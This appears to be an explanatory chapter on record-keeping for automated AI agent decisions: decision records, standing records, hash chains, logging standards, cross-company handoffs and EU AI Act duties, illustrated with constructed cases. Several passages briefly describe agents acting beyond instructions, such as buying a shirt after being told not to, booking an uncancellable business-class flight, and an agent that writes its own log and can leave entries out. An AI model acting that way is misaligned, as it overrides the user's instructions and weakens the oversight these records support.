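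A decision record stores the facts that link one automated decision to its inputs, rules, authority and approvals. This one describes the first late refund in the constructed refund case, with some details added.

| Field | Entry (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refund of $92 on order 58-2071, Saturday, 07:12 |
| Outside reference | The payment processor's number for the same payment |
| Request | Customer asked at 07:09 to return a pair of boots |
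| Facts received | Bought 45 days earlier for $92 |
| Software | Agent configuration 14, which fixes the model version, instructions and settings |
| Policy the agent used | Returns policy, version 6 (60 days), from the agent's document store |
| Policy in force | Returns policy, version 7 (30 days), from the website's publishing system |
| Authority | Permission 31: refunds up to $300 each, granted by the finance director on 3 February |
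| Checks | Amount within limit: passed. Within return period: passed, 45 days of 60. Daily total: no such check |
| Approver | None; permission 31 lets the agent pay alone |
| Process owner that day | The returns process owner, from the owner register |
| Messages | Confirmation to the customer at 07:13; nobody inside the company |
| Activity log | Run 20417 |

Software could have prevented most of the loss by comparing the two lines about the policy before the agent paid. They already differed at 07:12 on Saturday, more than 50 hours before the finance clerk noticed the unusual total. A rule that stopped payments whenever the versions differed would have held every refund that weekend, including the 275 valid ones, until somebody corrected the agent's copy. The comparison works only because the lines come from different systems; if both came from the agent's document store, they would always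 match.

Entries such as "none" and "no such check" save reviewers from searching for an approval that never existed. The record has no field for the agent's explanation because such explanations are weak evidence. Any reasoning the agent wrote at the time stays in the activity log, where reviewers can find it by run number.

It also matters when the system writes the record. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format, Sharif (2026) points out that an entry written after an action cannot prove that any check came first. The format therefore requires the system to record a refusal before the action would have run. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, it calls for one entry before any payment and another afterwards. If only the first exists, reviewers know that the agent had permission to pay but must ask the payment processor whether the money went out.

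Most people affected by a decision will never need the whole record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view of the same record. Auditors might see the policy versions and permissions. A customer needs to know what happened to her order, which company is responsible and how to challenge the decision. She also needs a reference number that staff can use to find the rest of the record.

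### What the renewal and the vendor approval need

In the constructed case of the missed renewal, the company needed a record that a decision was due. If it had kept one, its contract register might have contained these entries.

| Date | Entry (constructed) |
|---|---|
| 3 August | Decision due by 2 November: renew, reduce or cancel. Current price $240,000 |
| 3 August | Person deciding: blank. Alert sent to the purchasing director |
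| 12 October | Vendor's notice received: $256,800 from 1 January. Seats in use: 55% |
| 26 October | Still no decision. Alert sent to the finance director, who can cancel |
| 2 November | Deadline passed without a decision |

The alerts matter more than the last entry, because on 26 October the finance director would still have had a week to act.

For the vendor approval, each decision record needs the score, the threshold in force, the version of the restricted list and a reference to whoever set the threshold. The company should save scores below the threshold as well as alerts, or it will have no record of the score of 81. Sharif's standard field for sanctions checks allows only "clear", "match" or "error", so it would list the restricted vendor as "clear". A company using the format would have to add a field for the score.

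The threshold needs an entry of its own. If the head of compliance had chosen 85 deliberately, she might have written:

*Alert at 85 or more, from 1 March. I considered 80, which would add about 92 alerts a quarter, or 31 hours of work. In a test of 200 altered names, 85 missed 40 and 80 missed 12. I accept this until 1 September, when I will repeat the test.*

Reviewers might still think she chose badly, but they would know who chose, what she knew and what she was willing to miss.

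### Standing records

That one entry would explain the threshold for all 1,150 vendors approved in the quarter. It is a standing record, which describes an arrangement that applies to many decisions, and each decision record only has to refer to it. A deployer needs four kinds:

- a register of who owns each automated process, with start and end dates;
- permission grants, with their limits and the name of the person who granted them;
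- a history of changes to rules, instructions, models and settings;
- risk acceptances, in which a named person agrees to live with a known weakness until a certain date.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which show how it ran, and records *about* it, which show how people commissioned, built and monitored it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes saving an agent's objectives, permissions and policies when it starts, and recording its actions and decisions in journals as it works.

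Standing records go wrong when somebody overwrites them. Many systems have a settings page that shows today's permissions, but a reviewer needs those that applied on the day of the error. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore treat authority as changing over time. They give each grant, extension or withdrawal its own entry, which records the old state, the new state, the cause and the person responsible, so that an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

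A company can test its standing records in a few minutes by picking a process and asking who owned it six months ago, what the software was allowed to do then and which rules it had. If the answers depend on one employee's memory, the records are incomplete.

### Why an activity log does not show who was responsible

Sharif's draft includes a complete log of an agent transferring £500. The log has six entries covering 1.21 seconds: the session starts, the agent requests a sanctions check, the result comes back clear, the system authorises the payment under "payment-policy-v3.2", the agent sends the money, and the session closes. The log also records the agent's version, the model, the tools the agent could use and the list it screened against.

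The log does not name a person. A reviewer who thought the payment was wrong would still have to find out who wrote version 3.2 of the policy, who gave the agent the payment tool and who asked for the transfer. Those people probably acted weeks earlier, in other systems. A more detailed log of the same 1.21 seconds would not help, because responsibility depends on duties and permissions that existed before the agent started. Kühlewind and Birkholz make the same complaint about traditional financial logs, which may record "payment executed" without linking it to what the user wanted or who approved it.

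The draft has an optional field for human intervention, but to protect privacy it recommends entering a role or pseudonym instead of a name. That is reasonable if the company also keeps the owner register, which shows who held the role that day.

Ordinary logs can be weak evidence even of what the software did. *AUDITA* points out that engineers built them for debugging, so they do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arrived or whether any are missing. It proposes that every participant sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it is acting on. This captures only influence that passes through the recorded messages. If a director tells a technician in the corridor to skip a test, the technician's signed change will look like his own idea.

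### How a hash chain exposes changes

A company can make later changes to its log detectable with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change almost always gives a different one. In a hash chain, each new record contains the hash of the record before it.

A toy version with small numbers shows the principle. Suppose each record holds a refund amount and the previous record's code, and the computer calculates the record's own code like this:

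code = remainder of (7 × previous code + amount) ÷ 97

| Record | Amount | Previous code, stored in the record | Its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $84 | 0 | 84 |
| 2 | $60 | 84 | 66 |
| 3 | $129 | 66 | 9 |
| 4 | $45 | 9 | 11 |

A month later, a dishonest employee changes the amount in record 2 to $50. An auditor checks the chain in order:

1. She recalculates the code of record 1, gets 84 and finds 84 stored in record 2.
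2. She recalculates the code of record 2 and gets 56, because 7 × 84 + 50 = 638, which leaves a remainder of 56.
3. She finds 66 stored in record 3, so somebody has changed record 2 or the code in record 3.

A more careful employee would also change the stored code in record 3 to 56. That would give record 3 a new code, 36, which he would have to copy into record 4, and the final code would become 6. The chain would then be consistent, and the auditor could detect the fraud only if somebody outside the employee's control had written down the original final code, 11. Sharif therefore recommends storing a summary hash of each session in a separate system that accepts new entries but no changes, preferably one run by a compliance team or an outside auditor. The company can then compare the two copies every hour or day.

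The toy formula is easy to cheat. Changing the $60 to $157 leaves the code at 66, because the amounts differ by 97. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character hashes. No two texts with the same SHA-256 hash are publicly known.

A chain protects records only after they exist. If the agent writes its own log, it can leave something out, and the remaining entries will still link correctly. Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as the gateway that the agent sends its requests through, write the log wherever the agent has a verified identity. A chain also preserves mistakes. If the Post Office had put Horizon's accounts in a hash chain, it could have proved that nobody had altered the false shortfalls since the software produced them.

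Deletion is harder, because removing a customer's data breaks the link to the next record. Sharif's solution replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so a checker can accept the gap. But the chain doesn't protect the tombstone's wording, including the stated reason for the deletion. Someone who wanted to hide a record could claim the customer had asked for its removal, so the company should also keep the customer's request, or at least a reference to it.

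### Standards for agents' logs

No standard yet covers all seven questions. The one closest to everyday use comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software companies common names for performance data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describe how to record events such as starting an agent or running a tool. The conventions are still marked "Development", and TrueFoundry, a software company, warned in August 2026 against assuming the names were final.

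Engineers use this data mainly to find out why software is slow or failing. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The full text of prompts and tool results is recorded only if a company chooses to record it. In the constructed refund case, a log without that text could show that the agent looked up the returns policy and how long the lookup took, but not that the policy still listed 60 days.

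The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several competing proposals for audit records. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission does not mean the IETF supports it. Sharif's draft is an individual submission that takes its levels of trust in an agent from another of his drafts. Hood (2026) proposes a log in which the audited party cannot forge its own trail. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would give the evidence to an independent custodian. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and the versions by Hood and Emirdag had both expired by December 2026.

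A company buying software now can require the supplier to export complete records in a common file format, with stable identifiers and times in UTC. It should not wait for one standard to prevail, because it can convert the records later if that happens.

### Handoffs between companies

Even complete records may not settle a dispute when each company holds only its own part. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three can be accurate, but none connects the purchase to the instruction.

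The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, a digital pass that the customer may have approved weeks earlier. The token covered the account in general, and the retailer never saw the instruction not to buy, which applied only to that day's task.

Luitel proposes sending the limits with the task. The agent's provider would turn the user's request into rules that other companies' software can check, such as "no purchase", and ask the user to approve them. It would then sign them digitally, so others could tell who issued them and whether anyone had changed them. The retailer would check the rules before accepting an order, and every company would keep the same task reference in its records.

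The reference matters when an agent makes many small purchases. Mayer Brown gives the example of an agent that kept reordering a $100 chair. With a limit of $1,000, each order would be within the limit, and a seller could stop the eleventh only by adding up the orders made under the same reference. If the agent spread the orders among several sellers, none of them would see the total, so the payment service or the agent's provider would have to keep count.

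Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already creates records of the limits a user approved and the information each participant received. Luitel notes that it does not specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but would not expressly require records that link up across companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed starting with agents that work inside a single organisation.

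Kühlewind and Birkholz, of the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose that the user's system, the agents and the outside services keep separate records with a shared identifier. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Linked records could show which agent changed the request. The proposal cannot help if a service refuses to record what it received, or if all the companies collude.

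Refusal is a realistic worry. The Observer article argues that a record of a handoff also assigns blame, so every company in the chain has a reason not to create one. It says aviation got its maintenance records because insurers and buyers demanded them. Until customers of AI agents demand similar records, a company can at least save an exact copy of everything its agent sends to or receives from another company, along with the other side's reference number. In the constructed renewal case, those copies would prove when the vendor's notice arrived and what it said about the price.

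### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically while they operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which does more than the logs to establish who is responsible.

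These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The duties will apply in 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Legislators wanted the technical standards to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Sharif's draft, dated three weeks after the change, still gives the old date of August 2026.

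The Act would not normally cover any of the three constructed cases. Its high-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025), but not paying refunds, filing contract notices or checking corporate vendors against a restricted list. They do include recruitment and some decisions about people's work, so a company should take legal advice if its onboarding agent also chooses between individual freelancers or if it uses AI to evaluate staff from their approval records.

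Six months would in any case be too short a time to keep logs for a business dispute. Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot took place in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled 15 months later. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had to rely on the customer's screenshot.

### What record-keeping costs

Storage is usually the smallest cost. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day needs between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. That format stores hashes of the messages instead of their text, so a company that wants to read the messages needs more space. Keeping 100 kilobytes of text for each of the retailer's 412 weekend refunds would still take only about 41 megabytes.

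Privacy is a harder problem because a complete log contains customers' names, complaints and sometimes health information. Data protection law generally requires companies to collect no more than they need and delete it when they no longer need it. Storing hashes instead reduces the risk but makes the log less useful. A hash can confirm that a policy text is the one the agent received, but it can't be used to recover the text if nobody kept a copy. Hashes also don't always hide personal data, since anyone who knows that a field contains a phone number can hash every possible number and look for a match. A sensible compromise is to keep policy texts in full, because they contain no customer data, and to keep conversations for a shorter time with access limited to a few people.

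Records can also be used against the company that keeps them. If a head of compliance writes that she accepts missing 40 altered names in 200, a sanctions regulator may later quote her. Writing nothing is risky too, though some managers will think it safer. Air Canada lost partly because it produced so little evidence. Deleting records selectively is worse. In American federal courts, a judge may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable if a party destroyed it to keep it from the other side. The safest course is to follow a fixed deletion schedule and suspend it when a dispute is likely.

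The least obvious drawback is the effect on staff. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They borrow the idea of "capture" from the researcher Philip Agre, who observed in 1993 that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Their example is an office that records when employees badge in. Some staff responded by "coffee badging", coming in briefly to register and then leaving. Amazon reacted by counting only visits of at least two hours.

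In the survey, 58% of respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of them thought the change was positive. One said staff had become more careful with customers' details. But 23% said employees had tried to resist or avoid the records, and 47% said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling", and another described people changing large amounts of data to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

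These figures are only a rough guide. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. The 23% is the share of respondents who had noticed resistance, so it does not show how many employees resist. The survey also covered algorithmic systems in general, which may differ from AI agents. Still, an organisation has little reason to expect honest records from people who believe managers will use those records for something else.

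Approval records are especially easy to distort. If approvers learn that reviewers look for very short approval times, some will leave each payment on the screen for two minutes while they do something else. If the company makes them type a reason, it will collect thousands of entries containing only "OK". It is better to ask for reasons only when somebody overrides a warning or departs from the rule, and to store approval times where line managers cannot see them. The company should tell staff in advance who may open those records and for what purpose.

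Software cannot write every record. In the survey, 47% of organisations still kept some by hand, most often those on a system's design and updates. These standing records take up the time of people who understand the process, but they also explain the most decisions, so a company with little time should prioritise them.

### What a small firm can drop

Suppose a shop with six employees uses an AI agent that pays about 20 refunds a week. The payment processor already keeps an independent list of refunds, and the owner can look up a disputed conversation in the agent's log, so the shop doesn't need hash chains, digital signatures, approval times or a separate decision record for every refund. Instead of running a tamper-proof archive, she can email a copy of the log to the shop's outside accountant every month, after removing customer details the accountant doesn't need. That leaves a dated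 copy that nobody at the shop can change. She should check how long the supplier keeps the log, because a monthly download is too late if the supplier deletes it after two weeks.

The shop still needs a one-page list of its automated processes, showing who owns each one, what it may spend and how to switch it off. It also needs dated copies of the returns policy and the agent's instructions, and a calendar of contract deadlines with a name beside each. Whoever changes the policy should save the old version, update the agent's copy and note the date, which takes about five minutes.

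Sanctions law applies to small firms too, as Pegasus, a freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, found out. If the shop buys from foreign suppliers, it should save the result of each sanctions check, with the date, the exact name searched and the closest match.
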